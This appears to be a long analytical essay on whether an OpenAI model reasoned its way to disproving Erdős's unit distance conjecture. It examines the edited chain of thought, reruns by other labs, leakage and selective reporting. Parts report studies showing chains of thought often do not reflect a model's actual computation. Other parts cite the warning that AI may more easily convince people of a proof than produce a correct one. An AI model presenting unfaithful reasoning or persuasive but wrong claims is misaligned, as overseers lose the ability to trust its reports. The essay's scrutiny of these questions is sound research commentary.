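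Other results make it more plausible that GPT-5.5 could do the mathematics. Huang (2026), in *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*, reports that a simple agent built on the Pro version disproved the sum-product conjecture, a neighbouring problem, in seven of eight trials, using prompts that didn't mention the particular problem. For the unit distance problem, *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes an offline run in which many copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the central structure of OpenAI's solution. Neither experiment shows how much a hint helps, because neither compares runs with and without one.

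### Would the right experts have found it?

Wood writes in the Alon and colleagues paper that if people with the same expertise as its authors had assembled a month earlier to look for a counterexample, they would have found one. She supposes they would have spent about as much time on it as the authors later spent reading and thinking about the AI's solution. But she adds that without the AI's proof, there was no particular reason for anyone to assemble such a group, or for its members to agree to work on this problem.

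Her hypothetical group has a considerable head start. Its members already know to look for a counterexample, and whoever chose them has decided that number theory is relevant. In Gowers's terms, they have the hint that would have surprised combinatorialists most and part of the hint about generalising the grid. They still have to discover that the degree should grow.

The human disproof of the sum-product conjecture gives Wood some support, since Bloom, Sawin and their colleagues completed it before the end of May. Experts can evidently work very quickly once they know which direction to take, but this doesn't show that they would have found the direction themselves.

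Tsimerman's experience suggests otherwise. He was one of the nine, and he had looked for a counterexample and considered fields of increasing degree without finding the proof. He worked alone and only briefly, so his failure doesn't refute Wood's claim about a whole group, but he knows first-hand how the problem looked before anyone had solved it. He warns in the companion paper that people are easily tempted to call a proof obvious once they have seen it finished. He says that nothing in the final solution is very surprising, but that there are many ways to set up the construction, and it is hard to keep one's intuition while trying them.

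Nobody can now run Wood's experiment on these experts, because they all know the answer. Hindsight also tends to distort judgements like her estimate. The estimate may well be right, since a group that included Sawin would have had a much better chance than one person working briefly, but Tsimerman's account is a good reason not to rely heavily on it.

If Wood is right, the proof is weaker evidence of exceptional ability, because a few good mathematicians who were paying attention could have found the step. But that wouldn't mean the model had retrieved the proof. If the experts had found the same construction in two weeks, everyone would have said that they had reasoned their way to it.

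If Tsimerman is right, the case for reasoning is somewhat stronger. A system that only combined familiar results would have had many chances to choose primes that were too large or fields whose discriminants grew too fast. The AI made choices that fit, which suggests that it used the requirements of the problem to make them. But Tsimerman also thinks that AI has an advantage because it can "play for longer" without getting overwhelmed, and playing for longer can include a lot of trial and error.

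The change from a fixed field to fields of growing degree would reveal the most about how the system found the proof. Someone reasoning about the problem might calculate what a fixed field gives, notice that the degree cancels out, and ask what would have to change for the degree to matter. A system working through a list of standard techniques could try growing degree without noticing the cancellation, and both could produce the same three-page proof.

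## What the written reasoning and the model's internals can show

The model's chain of thought should show how it came to raise the degree, but the public has only an edited version. OpenAI's announcement links to an "abridged version", whose abstract describes it as a "rewritten summary". According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, two human experts rewrote it with the help of Codex. Smithsonian Magazine reported that OpenAI didn't release the original output. OpenAI has withheld its reasoning models' raw chains of thought since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy.

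The published document has 125 numbered pages. Scientific American wrote of "hundreds of pages", but it was describing the model's own working, so both figures can be right if OpenAI removed much of it. Outside experts saw only the edited version, so Arul Shankar's and Timothy Gowers's comments in the companion paper about the chain of thought refer to that version.

### The first 38 pages

In the edited version, the model starts from Erdős's count of unit pairs and looks for a loophole in the wording of the conjecture. By the second page it is trying to build a counterexample. It takes d arrows of length 1 and makes a point from the sum of each subset of them. Three arrows give 8 points and 12 unit pairs, like the corners and edges of a cube drawn on paper. For n points, this construction gives about (n log₂ n)/2 unit pairs, which is fewer than Erdős's grid gives when n is large.

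Next the model tries roots of unity, which are the corners of a regular polygon drawn inside the unit circle. The number fields they generate are called cyclotomic fields. A polygon with m corners supplies m arrows, but the arrows are nearly independent, so the set of points needs almost one dimension per arrow. The model drops the idea, then tries it again on page 19 with the same result.

The written reasoning also includes several attempts to prove the conjecture. One uses Guth and Katz's work on distances, but this gives a bound of about n^(3/2), worse than the known n^(4/3). Another uses the fact that the points in any finite arrangement can be given algebraic coordinates without losing any unit pairs. The number field containing those coordinates may have an enormous degree, which makes it useless for a proof. Page 6 contains the suggestion that the degree might instead be "a source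 of possible counterexamples", followed by "Number fields deserve a closer look." Alon and colleagues quote this passage and compare it to Noga Alon's view that such geometry problems are closely tied to number theory.

The main idea of the proof appears only two pages later, and the model rejects it. It calculates that if the prime 2 split completely in fields of higher and higher degree, n points could have about n² unit pairs. It writes "That cannot be right", because n points can have at most about n^(4/3) unit pairs. It guesses that the numbers involved must be huge in some of the other embeddings, which would make the set of points much larger. On page 9 it considers "a tower with bounded root discriminant and a fixed prime splitting completely", but it finds no theorem that would control the sizes, and it moves on.

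Much of pages 13 to 35 is about units, which are integers with integer reciprocals. The model looks for fields in which many units have absolute value 1 in one chosen embedding. A rough count suggests that these would refute the conjecture, and on page 24 the model writes, "This seems too easy. Where is the catch?" It explains the catch most clearly on page 35. The count relied on the average density of a lattice, which doesn't determine how many points a particular small region contains. For example, a lattice with spacing 0.01 in one direction and 100 in the other has one point per unit of area on average, like a square grid with spacing 1, but a small square may contain only points from a single row, or none. The model couldn't find fields in which it could rule this out.

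### From "Suppose optimistically" to the proof

On page 28 the model returns to the idea of a fixed prime that splits completely. It uses the fact that α/ᾱ has absolute value 1 in one embedding, but again adds a large penalty for the size of α in the others. On page 39 it writes that in a CM field the ratio has absolute value 1 in every embedding. The size of α then doesn't matter, and the penalty that made the model reject the idea on page 9 disappears.

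A few paragraphs later comes the passage that Shankar considers crucial. It begins "Suppose optimistically that", and goes on to imagine a CM field of high degree in which a fixed prime splits completely and each of its factors consists of the multiples of a single number. The model calls the resulting construction "frightening", because it would give a fixed power of n more unit pairs than the conjecture allows. Most of the remaining 86 pages known to bear on the proof deal with difficulties such as these:

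| Difficulty | Page | How the model deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| The lattice may be too distorted to have the expected number of points in the chosen region | 41 | It averages over all shifts of the lattice (page 42) |
| Too few of the products of prime factors may consist of the multiples of one number | 41 | It compares products in the same class with each other (pages 49–50) |
| The fields in the tower it first considers may not be CM fields | 46 | It uses a totally real tower and adds i afterwards (page 46) |
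| Choosing the split primes first can make the root discriminant too large | 51 | It chooses the base field first (page 51) |
| The class number may grow too quickly with the degree | 52 | It bounds the class number by counting ideals (page 118) |

The second difficulty in the table involved a mistake. The proof needed many products in the class of ideals that each consist of the multiples of a single number, and the model tried to get them from the pigeonhole principle. But if you put 100 letters into 10 pigeonholes, you know only that some pigeonhole has at least 10 letters, and the one you care about may be empty. The written reasoning expresses doubt about this step on page 41 and corrects it on page 49 by taking the fullest class and dividing every ideal in it by one fixed member. The quotients are in the class the proof needs, and the proof uses them.

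The model also returns to cyclotomic fields on page 42, this time with split primes. It gets Erdős's bound again, because the smallest prime that splits completely in these fields grows with the degree. The model infers that it needs a bounded root discriminant and primes that stay fixed as the degree grows, and writes that "Class field towers with split primes look like the natural source." This passage comes close to the best sign of guided inference, in which a calculation fails and the model identifies why, then uses that reason to choose what to try next.

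Shankar writes that the model went through ideas quickly until it reached the crucial one and then "honed in on the proof quite methodically". He adds that it spent a significant majority of its thoughts looking for a counterexample. He takes this as evidence of some mixture of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a predisposition towards constructions.

"Methodically" slightly overstates how orderly the reasoning is. On page 51 the model decides to choose the base field first, but it then returns to the same problem for several pages. On page 59 it repeats the pigeonhole mistake it had corrected ten pages earlier, and it also goes back to an analogy with finite fields that it had already rejected at least three times. The model may have lost track of its progress, or the editors may have joined passages that were further apart in the original.

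By page 118 the model has a complete outline that uses a tower whose degrees are powers of 2. On the next page it starts again with powers of 3, to avoid complications with real embeddings and with a finer version of the class group. On page 120 of the edited text, it writes that using an odd prime "removes the dyadic infinite-prime nuisance entirely". The chain of thought gives a fuller reason for this choice than the single line about "nuisances" that Alon and colleagues mention, and that reason fits the one in the model's final answer.

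### An argument that the model reasoned

One can turn the chain of thought into an argument against retrieval:

1. The text contains dead ends, checks and corrections that gradually lead to the proof.
2. A model working out the problem would write such a text, and a model recalling a finished proof would not.
3. The text records the computation that produced the proof.
4. So the model worked out the proof.

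The published text clearly fits the description in the first step. But its editors knew the outcome, and they may have kept passages that pointed towards the proof and cut others that led nowhere. This matters most for the early hints on pages 8 and 9, which look much more significant in a 125-page summary than they might in a far longer original. The editing is less likely to explain the change from powers of 2 to powers of 3, since an editor would have had little reason to add a second version of a proof that already worked.

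Somebody copying a proof wouldn't normally write like this, but reasoning models learn to write text that looks like thinking, so a model could write "Where is the catch?" out of habit. Finding a real gap and filling it correctly is harder to explain as imitation. The pigeonhole correction did fill such a gap, and the finished proof depends on it.

The chain of thought also shows plenty of recall. It refers to "folklore", to half-remembered theorems, and on page 10 to a "MathOverflow-style" example that corrects one of the model's guesses (MathOverflow is a website where mathematicians answer each other's questions). It mentions Hajir and Maire at least three times in connection with towers in which chosen primes split, which gives some support to Victor Wang's suspicion that the model drew on their work. Page 44 includes a comparison between the model's count of arrows and a similar count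 in the theory of error-correcting codes. If the editors reported these passages accurately, the model could recall some of the neighbouring work that its final answer didn't credit.

If the text is an accurate record, the model recalled many theorems and analogies and then worked out whether they could be made to fit the problem. The text gives no sign that the model recalled a complete disproof.

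### Whether models use what they write

The claim that the text records the computation is the weakest part of the argument. It is true only if the published version is faithful to the original, which only OpenAI can check, and the original is faithful to what went on inside the model. Experiments on other models give reasons to doubt the second condition.

Quanta Magazine reports that in 2025 Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced all the correct chains of thought in a model's training data with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. A model the group trained only on correct chains still sometimes wrote an invalid one before giving the right answer. In a 2024 experiment at New York University, with models that are now old, meaningless strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought.

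A 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley found that between 30% and 60% of the steps in the chains of thought of leading open models at the time had "minimal causal impact" on their answers to benchmark maths questions. Removing half the steps barely affected the models' performance. The unit distance text often repeats itself, so it wouldn't be surprising if a similar proportion of its steps had little effect.

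Kambhampati hypothesizes that these models perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. He compares a chain of thought to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory. The words may help you recall something useful even if they don't describe how you got there. He also thinks that some systems succeed partly because ordinary software checks their output.

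Quanta asked Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI whether the unit distance proof had depended on a tool such as Lean. Bubeck said that the model was "reasoning like a human would" and that people don't use Lean when they reason. He evidently meant that the model had found the proof through its chain of thought alone. But Kambhampati disputes that the model reasons as a human would, and Bubeck's description doesn't settle the matter.

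Bubeck also dismissed the findings of some critical research from Apple as the result of a training quirk that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have. That research was about models failing on harder versions of puzzles, and a model can stop failing without its chain of thought becoming more accurate. The researchers Quanta interviewed agreed, though, that negative results, especially from smaller open models, may not apply to the newest systems.

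The name "chain of thought" makes it easy to assume too much. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND". He suggested calling such a part "G0034" and seeing whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. If OpenAI had called the 125 pages it published "intermediate text", the expressions of surprise and doubt would probably seem less impressive, but the corrected pigeonhole step would still need an explanation.

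None of these experiments shows that models don't reason. A model that gets the right answer after writing nonsense must be computing it in a way that doesn't depend on what the words mean. In the companion paper, Gowers sees no obvious sign in the chain of thought that AI explores possible ideas much less efficiently than people do, but he suspects there could be a lot of additional "actual thought" behind each step. In that case, the text would leave out part of the reasoning.

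### Why a long proof may need the text

The written reasoning is likely to matter more on a research problem than on a short puzzle. A typical language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers. When it processes later tokens, it can use what it computed for earlier ones, but it can't feed a result from a high layer back into a lower layer unless it writes the result down and reads it again. If a calculation needs more consecutive steps than the model has layers, some intermediate results have to pass through the text.

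Strings of dots can't replace the text in a calculation where each step depends on earlier results. They let the model compute more things at once, but every dot is the same, so a dot can't carry a result from one step to the next. A model may also be able to guess the answer to a benchmark question before it has written anything, so it may not need the explanation it writes. Guessing isn't enough for a proof, because even if a model guesses correctly that the unit distance conjecture is false, it still has to supply the fields, the arrows and the bounds that disprove it.

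The steps of this proof depend on each other in this way. Correcting the pigeonhole mistake meant dividing one ideal by another, which can double the powers of the primes in the denominator. The model therefore had to use Q² as the common denominator, where Q is the product of the split primes. Q² also appears in its bound on the number of points, and so affects how far the exponent is above 1. If OpenAI's model has the usual design, it almost certainly had to carry some of these results forward in writing.

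This shows that some of the text must have contributed to the proof, which is a weaker claim than the argument needed. It doesn't show that every passage contributed, or that the words meant to the model what they mean to a mathematician. OpenAI could find out more by deleting one passage from the original and letting the model continue from there. If the model usually failed without the observation about CM fields on page 39 but did just as well without the discussion of finite fields, that would be good evidence that it was using the content of what it had written.

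### Evidence from inside models

Researchers can also examine a model's weights, or parameters, instead of what it writes. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, did this in 2025 in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They estimated how much a small open model's average error would change if they altered its weights in different ways. Altering weights that help with many kinds of text has a large effect on the average error, while altering those that store one particular passage has very little.

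The researchers then removed the components that had little effect on the average. The model's ability to recite memorised passages fell by 97%, but its logical reasoning largely survived. The model also got considerably worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, though it could still answer questions about facts given in the prompt.

This is fairly direct evidence that a model can reason without relying on memorised training data. The result for arithmetic is harder to interpret, because one might have expected calculation to survive along with logic. The model may have memorised many sums without learning to calculate. Or it may calculate using precise components that few other tasks use, which the researchers removed along with the memorised passages. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

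Nobody appears to have published a similar study of the model that disproved the conjecture, and outsiders can't do one without its weights. Even with them, removing the model's memory alone would be a poor test, because the model needed to know the Golod-Shafarevich theorem, and a mathematician who had forgotten it would probably also fail to find the proof. A fairer test would give the altered model the necessary theorems in its prompt and check whether it could still work out how to apply them to points in the plane.

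## Repeated runs and other models

Running the same model on the problem again can show whether the first success was a fluke, and running other companies' models can show whether they can do the same. Neither test requires access to the model's weights or its original chain of thought. But anyone who tried this after 20 May 2026 already knew that the conjecture was false.

### OpenAI's own reruns

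After verifying the proof, OpenAI ran its models on the problem again with varying amounts of test-time compute and measured how often they succeeded. The announcement shows the results in a chart, but the text doesn't give the success rates, the number of runs or the prompt.

Recall and reasoning should respond differently to extra compute. If a model has stored a complete proof and can easily retrieve it, it should succeed about as often with little compute as with a lot, because writing out three pages takes little computation. If it has to try out fields and repair mistakes, short runs should usually fail and longer ones should do better. A success rate that rises with compute would fit search or inference better than simple recall. Blind search through possible texts would fit worst, since it would practically never succeed.

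A success rate that rises with compute wouldn't rule out recall, though. Suppose a model recalls a stored proof in only 1% of attempts. If more compute allows more attempts and a grader picks out the correct one, 69 attempts are enough for a 50% chance of success. Comparing one long run with several short ones would be more informative. If a short run succeeds 10% of the time, two independent short runs have a 19% chance of producing at least one proof. If a single run of twice the length succeeded 40% of the time, its second half would have to be building on its first.

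Even that could be a slow kind of recall. Models often reproduce a memorised passage only when given its opening, and a chain of thought can supply that opening. A model might write about number fields for dozens of pages until its text resembled some partly memorised notes closely enough to trigger recall of the rest. In that case, successful runs should tend to end with the same proof and the same odd details, such as the tower with powers of 3. Different proofs would make a single memorised text a poor explanation. OpenAI published only one of its model's answers, so outsiders can't make this comparison.

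### What Mythos proved

Anthropic employees soon reported that their model Mythos could also solve the problem. One of them, Sholto Douglas, called its answer a "cute, simple proof", according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*. The employees used a harness, software that splits up the work and passes results between copies of a model. Isolated copies of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, each developed approaches to the problem. One copy then summarised these approaches for further copies, which worked independently.

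According to The Decoder, Mythos often took a different route from OpenAI's model but reportedly also found OpenAI's solution. Daniel Litt called the Mythos result "a bit worse", which is consistent with the simple construction described on Terence Tao's blog, What's new. That construction refutes only the strong version of the conjecture.

The simple construction starts with a product m of t different primes, each of which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. It looks for many numbers w in a large field for which w times its conjugate, ww̄, equals m. These numbers all have length √m, so rescaling turns them into arrows of length 1. In a large field, unique factorisation may fail, and OpenAI's model dealt with this by using ideals. The Mythos construction initially asks for less, namely that ww̄ be a multiple of m:

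1. In a field of degree D, each prime gives at least 2^(D/4) sublattices whose members all meet the weaker condition for that prime. Combining the t primes gives at least 2^(tD/4) sublattices that work for m.
2. By a theorem of Hermann Minkowski, a lattice whose cells are not too large must contain a short nonzero vector. Each sublattice therefore contains a number w that isn't much larger than √m in any embedding.
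3. For each of these numbers, ww̄ is m times some small number a. There are relatively few possible values of a, so by the pigeonhole principle many of the numbers share the same one. They all have the same length, √(am).

This uses much less number theory than OpenAI's proof, but the result is weaker. The field comes from adding i and the square roots of g primes to the rationals, so its degree is 2^(g+1). The possible values of a remain few enough only if g log g is much smaller than t, so t has to grow with the degree, and so do the primes. The exponent is about 1 + log 2/(4 log t), where log t is of the same order as log log log n, so it falls towards 1. Tao notes that using a class field tower instead of the square roots would recover the full result.

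Anthropic also published a proof that does use a class field tower, but it gets its arrows using units (integers with integer reciprocals) instead of dividing products of prime factors by their conjugates, as OpenAI's proof does.

The equation x⁴ − x³ − x² − x + 1 = 0 has a solution on the unit circle that is also a unit. Its powers also have length 1, so they give infinitely many arrows without denominators. But in another embedding it becomes about 1.72, and its tenth power becomes about 230. The region of the lattice must be large enough in that embedding to contain the powers, which makes the set of points larger.

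A single unit therefore gives too few arrows for the number of points it requires. Anthropic's proof uses fields with at least one real embedding and many complex ones. These fields have r independent units of the right kind, where r is the number of conjugate pairs of complex embeddings. The logarithms of the units' sizes form a lattice. Allowing sizes between e^(−T) and e^T gives at least T^r/V arrows, where V is the volume of one cell of this lattice. If V is at most A^r for some fixed A, then any T larger than A gives at least (T/A)^r arrows, which grows exponentially with r. A bounded root discriminant helps to bound V.

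This is close to an approach that OpenAI's model tried and abandoned. On the third page of its rewritten chain of thought, the model rejects units as a source of arrows in CM fields, because the only suitable ones there are roots of unity, such as 1, i, −1 and −i. Its later attempts with units failed because it couldn't guarantee that a particular region contained enough lattice points. Anthropic's proof uses a theorem by Johannes van der Corput that guarantees this if the region is convex and symmetric about the origin.

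"Mythos solved the problem" therefore refers to at least two results. The simple proof refutes the strong version of the conjecture. The proof that uses a class field tower appears to be aimed at the plain version, because the strong version can be refuted without a bounded root discriminant.

### The offline Gemini run

After OpenAI's announcement, Google researchers ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on the problem without internet access, using a harness called Colosseum that they describe in *Stellar Colosseum*. Many copies of the model propose strategies, and other copies check each one for counterexamples, hidden assumptions and misused theorems. Further copies then combine random groups of proposals, with the objections still attached. When a strategy seems concrete enough, the harness divides the proof into sections and has copies of the model write them. If the strategy isn't ready, or the finished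 proof has a fundamental flaw, the harness goes back to exploring strategies.

The unit distance run took 15 rounds of exploration, with partial results and failed attempts carried over from each round to the next, and ended with a 22-page draft. The researchers write that Colosseum independently found "the central architecture of the OpenAI solution". The draft does use towers in which nothing new ramifies, so the root discriminant stays bounded as the degree grows.

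Beyond that resemblance, the draft seems closer to Anthropic's proof with units than to OpenAI's proof with split primes. Its title is *A constructive lower bound for C₈₄ via unramified mixed-signature towers*, and "mixed-signature" means that the fields have both real and complex embeddings. OpenAI's proof uses CM fields, which have only complex ones. *Stellar Colosseum* also says that the draft uses "relative unit groups", which are finite in CM fields and so wouldn't supply enough arrows.

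Nobody appears to have published an independent check of the draft. *Stellar Colosseum* describes the draft as "pursuing" a bound with an explicit exponent above 1, a more cautious word than "proving". The researchers wrote up five other results from Colosseum in separate papers, but they cite only a GitHub draft for this one.

The draft may be incorrect. The researchers also tested the Colosseum harness with the same model on 300 theorem-proving tasks from recent computer science papers. An automated grader accepted only 54.0% of the proofs, though this was up from 30.3% when the model worked without the harness. The draft is therefore better evidence that Gemini can find the strategy than that it can prove the theorem.

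### What could have leaked

Leakage means that the answer, or a strong hint of it, reaches the model from outside, whether through training data, a web search, the prompt or the harness. Even the fact that the conjecture is false would be a valuable hint.

| | OpenAI's first run | OpenAI's reruns | Mythos | Colosseum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the training data end before 20 May 2026? | Yes | Unknown | Very probably | Unknown |
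| Could the model search the web? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Did the prompt reveal the answer? | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Did the people running it know the answer? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's first run has the best record, because its prompt is public and nobody was known to have a solution to give the model. However, the model's training data is undisclosed and might have contained an unpublished idea.

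The dates suggest that Mythos didn't learn the disproof in training. The one-page argument that AI systems formalised on 11 June uses the same kind of fields as the simple Mythos construction, so Mythos had probably found its proof within about three weeks of the announcement. Companies usually need much longer than that to train and test a large model. But The Decoder doesn't give the prompt or say whether the "isolated" copies were isolated from each other or from the internet.

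Colosseum had no internet access, but Gemini could still have seen OpenAI's proof in its training data, and *Stellar Colosseum* doesn't give a training cutoff. The draft's title also uses the name C₈₄, which the page *Erdős unit distance exponent* gives to the best exponent in the problem. That page records OpenAI's disproof and lists lower bounds above 1. If the researchers copied the problem from there, they may have copied the answer too. They could also have given the model only the definition, or added the label after the run.

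The wording of the task matters even if the prompt didn't mention OpenAI. A request for a better lower bound on C₈₄ already points towards a counterexample. Colosseum's standard instructions also require the model to keep an "affirmative route" to its target unless something refutes it. The harness would therefore have kept the model looking for a counterexample if the target was a lower bound above 1, but encouraged it to keep trying to prove Erdős's conjecture if that was the target.

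People who know that a solution exists can also influence a run without giving hints. After 14 unsuccessful rounds, a researcher working on an open problem might reasonably stop, but someone who knows that the problem has a fairly short solution has a good reason to run a fifteenth. *Stellar Colosseum* doesn't report who decided when to stop or whether other runs failed. The researchers also varied the number of parallel proposals between research problems, so they could have chosen a larger number for this one.

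### The sum-product conjecture

The four mathematicians who disproved the sum-product conjecture over the real numbers also had a strong hint, because they had just seen the idea of growing degree in OpenAI's proof. Bloom, one of the four, explained both disproofs in a blog post on 31 May, written for the "me-of-a-month-ago", who hadn't known much algebraic number theory.

The sum-product disproof requires less of its number fields than OpenAI's proof does, since it doesn't add i or require any primes to split. A Lean version assumes as an axiom Jacques Martinet's theorem, which supplies the fields. Lean's *Martinet's asymptotically-good totally real towers* outlines a proof using the same Golod-Shafarevich argument that shows the tower is infinite in the unit distance proof.

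The mathematicians still had to reason their way to a proof after getting the hint, and a model that gets the same hint from its prompt could do so too. Such leakage is therefore evidence against the model having discovered the idea independently, but it doesn't make the rest of the work retrieval. The reruns of the unit distance problem are stronger evidence that models can carry out the construction than that they would have thought of it unprompted.

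The GPT-5.5 Pro agent succeeded in seven of eight trials on the sum-product conjecture, which makes luck a poor explanation. The trials are weaker evidence of where the idea came from, because any stored hint would have been available in every trial.

### What agreement between laboratories shows

Agreement between different companies' models is fairly good evidence against one kind of leak, in which a mathematician pasted an unpublished disproof into ChatGPT and it ended up in OpenAI's training data. It would be surprising if the same private draft had also reached Anthropic and Google. If Mythos and Gemini can find the construction without help, such a draft isn't needed to explain how a model could find it.

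All three companies could, however, have collected a public source. Their models presumably learned from many of the same papers, textbooks and websites, so their successes aren't independent evidence, and neither was the systems' agreement on Erdős problem 397.

The differences between the proofs are more informative than the agreement, because models copying one complete proof should have produced more similar ones. One proof uses split primes in CM fields, another uses units in fields with both real and complex embeddings, and the simplest uses many square roots and Minkowski's theorem. But all three let the degree of the field grow, which was the idea that the experts found hardest to see. A single remark suggesting this could have led to all three proofs. For runs before the announcement, the remark would have had to be in the training data, while for later runs it could have come from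 the people running the models.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) discusses a lecture in which Tao makes a related point. He speaks of "the degree of contamination of the problem with prior literature", which ranges from a solution already in print to a new combination of known techniques. The unit distance proofs seem closer to a new combination. The reruns support that view, because several models could apparently get most or all of the way to a proof from the number theory they had in common.

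They don't show how much of this was search. Some of Colosseum's runs on open problems started each round with just over 100 proposals. If the unit distance run was one of them, 15 rounds would give about 1,500 proposals. By Timothy Gowers's measure of difficulty, that is roughly the number of possible hints ten or eleven bits long, so a search that large could have made up for not having a short hint. The system could use objections to earlier proposals in later rounds, so the search wouldn't have been blind. But a system that examines 1,500 strategies doesn't need to recognise the right one immediately, as long as its critics reject most of the wrong ones.

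## Failed attempts, selection and stricter tests

A model's failed attempts don't affect whether the proof it eventually finds is correct. But they matter for judging the model, because even an unreliable method will occasionally succeed if people use it often enough.

### What one success can show

Suppose a method works in 1% of attempts. The probability of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. For a method that works half the time, it is practically 100%. If a company is equally likely to have either method, learning that at least one of its 100 attempts succeeded raises the probability that it has the better one from 50% to only 61%. If the company had made only one attempt, learning that it succeeded would raise the probability to 98%.

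Trying many problems raises the chance of at least one success, just as repeated attempts at one problem do. In August 2026, 652 of the problems on Bloom's site were still unsolved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). A model with a 0.5% chance of solving each one would have about a 96% chance of solving at least one of them.

The unit distance result is more impressive than this suggests, because Bloom had put the problem in his top ten before OpenAI announced anything. A model with a 1% chance of solving each of those ten problems per attempt would have only about a 10% chance of solving at least one if it tried each once. With ten attempts at each, the chance would be back at 63%.

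OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many problems its model tried in May, how many attempts it made at each, how many others it solved or how many wrong proofs it offered. In August the company described ten new results as "a selection" in a statement quoted by Human Progress. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that there was no news of how many problems OpenAI had spent similar sums on without solving them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI did give a total for a later model, which had produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, but this doesn't reveal the success rate in May.

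Daniel Litt observes in the companion paper by Alon and colleagues that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from "trawling through entire problem lists" and solving some of them. Human mathematicians, by contrast, choose a few questions and try to understand them deeply. Searching a whole list is a sensible way to use a model, but readers need to know how long the list was to interpret a success.

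In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Terence Tao writes the general claim about AI's ability as a template: some tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, can do some research-level tasks with some success rate. The unit distance proof establishes that a version of this claim is true, but most of the details are still unspecified. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* reasonably calls results like this one an "existence proof" that AI can contribute to research mathematics.

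### Wrong proofs that nobody sees

Melanie Matchett Wood warns in the companion paper that the result doesn't show all the times AI has claimed to have a proof and been wrong. She expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to produce a correct one.

OpenAI used an automated grader to help decide which answers people should read. If correct proofs are rare, most of the proofs that even a fairly good grader passes can be wrong. Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs and 10 are correct. A grader that passes all the correct proofs and 5% of the wrong ones will pass about 60, about 50 of them wrong. People reading those 60 would still find the correct ones, but the public would see only the proofs that passed this review.

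Feng and colleagues ran Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems. An automated verifier narrowed the answers to about 200 that experts could grade, and the experts found fundamental errors in 137 of them. Another 50 were technically correct but relied on a reading of the problem that Erdős hadn't intended. Only 13 correctly answered the intended question, and most of those answers were already in the literature.

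### Success rates on fixed lists

Adamczewski and Bloom complain that announced solutions are "a numerator without a denominator". Their benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, supplies the denominator by fixing the problems in advance and reporting every result. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person resolved them. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, without internet access, and gets one attempt with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

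Of the five models they tested, only GPT-6 Astra solved anything, with two of the 68. They then gave it more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved three more:

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Distinct arguments, on first inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | 1 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | 3 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | 3 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | 1 |
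| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | 1 |

The model also made 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, and every attempt failed. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. The success rate evidently varies widely between problems, so a model with a low average may solve a few problems almost every time and most never. The distinct arguments for problems 74 and 126 are some evidence that the model wasn't reciting one memorised proof.

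Problem 1, which dates from 1931, is to find how small the largest of n whole numbers can be if no two different groups of them have the same sum. Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". If a company had run these attempts in private, it could have announced that its model had solved Erdős's oldest open problem, and nobody outside would have known about the failures.

These rates may understate the model's mathematical ability, because the model also has to translate its proofs into Lean. Epoch AI reports that a later formalisation of the unit distance disproof took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive from first principles a deep result that the original 18-page paper could cite. That formalisation is more complete than Logical Intelligence's, which assumed two theorems.

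An earlier run used a less selective list. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-search agent on all 353 Erdős statements then in a public Lean library. The agent resolved nine statements, or about 2.5%. These came from seven problems, four of which it resolved unambiguously.

The rates are far higher for easier conjectures. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) randomly chose 200 conjectures from recent mathematics papers and gave them to a series of GPT models. The models proposed counterexamples to 70 and proofs of 55, and 84% of these passed review by another copy of the same model, but no experts checked them. Some counterexamples, such as a graph with only one point, seemed to rely on careless wording and were probably cases the conjecture was meant to exclude. Among the counterexamples from the first two rounds that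 passed review, about 60% were standard examples that a specialist would try early on.

A model could therefore have a success rate of 3% on one list of open problems and over 50% on another. Even an exact success rate for May would be hard to interpret without knowing which problems were in OpenAI's collection.

### Mossel's case for disclosure

The mathematician Elchanan Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, argues that companies disclose too little for anyone to test whether their models reason. He has called the problem a "refutability gap". His argument goes roughly as follows:

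1. A claim is scientific only if some evidence could refute it, as the philosopher Karl Popper held.
2. The evidence against a claim that a model reasoned its way to a discovery would be that it reproduced earlier work or got the idea from the people using it.
3. Outsiders can look for this evidence only if they have the training code, the training data, the model and the full transcript.
4. The companies behind the major commercial models don't release all of these.
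5. So the claim that these models reason is not yet scientific.

He adds that outsiders need a record of failed attempts, since selective reporting can exaggerate how useful a model is. They would also need to know what the same researchers could have achieved with the same resources but without AI.

OpenAI meets few of these demands in the unit distance case:

| What Mossel asks for | What OpenAI has published |
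|---|---|
| Training code | Nothing |
| Searchable training data | Nothing, not even the training cutoff |
| Architecture and weights | Nothing |
| Full transcript | The prompt, the final answer and an edited chain of thought |
| Failed attempts | A chart of success rates for this problem, but nothing about the others |
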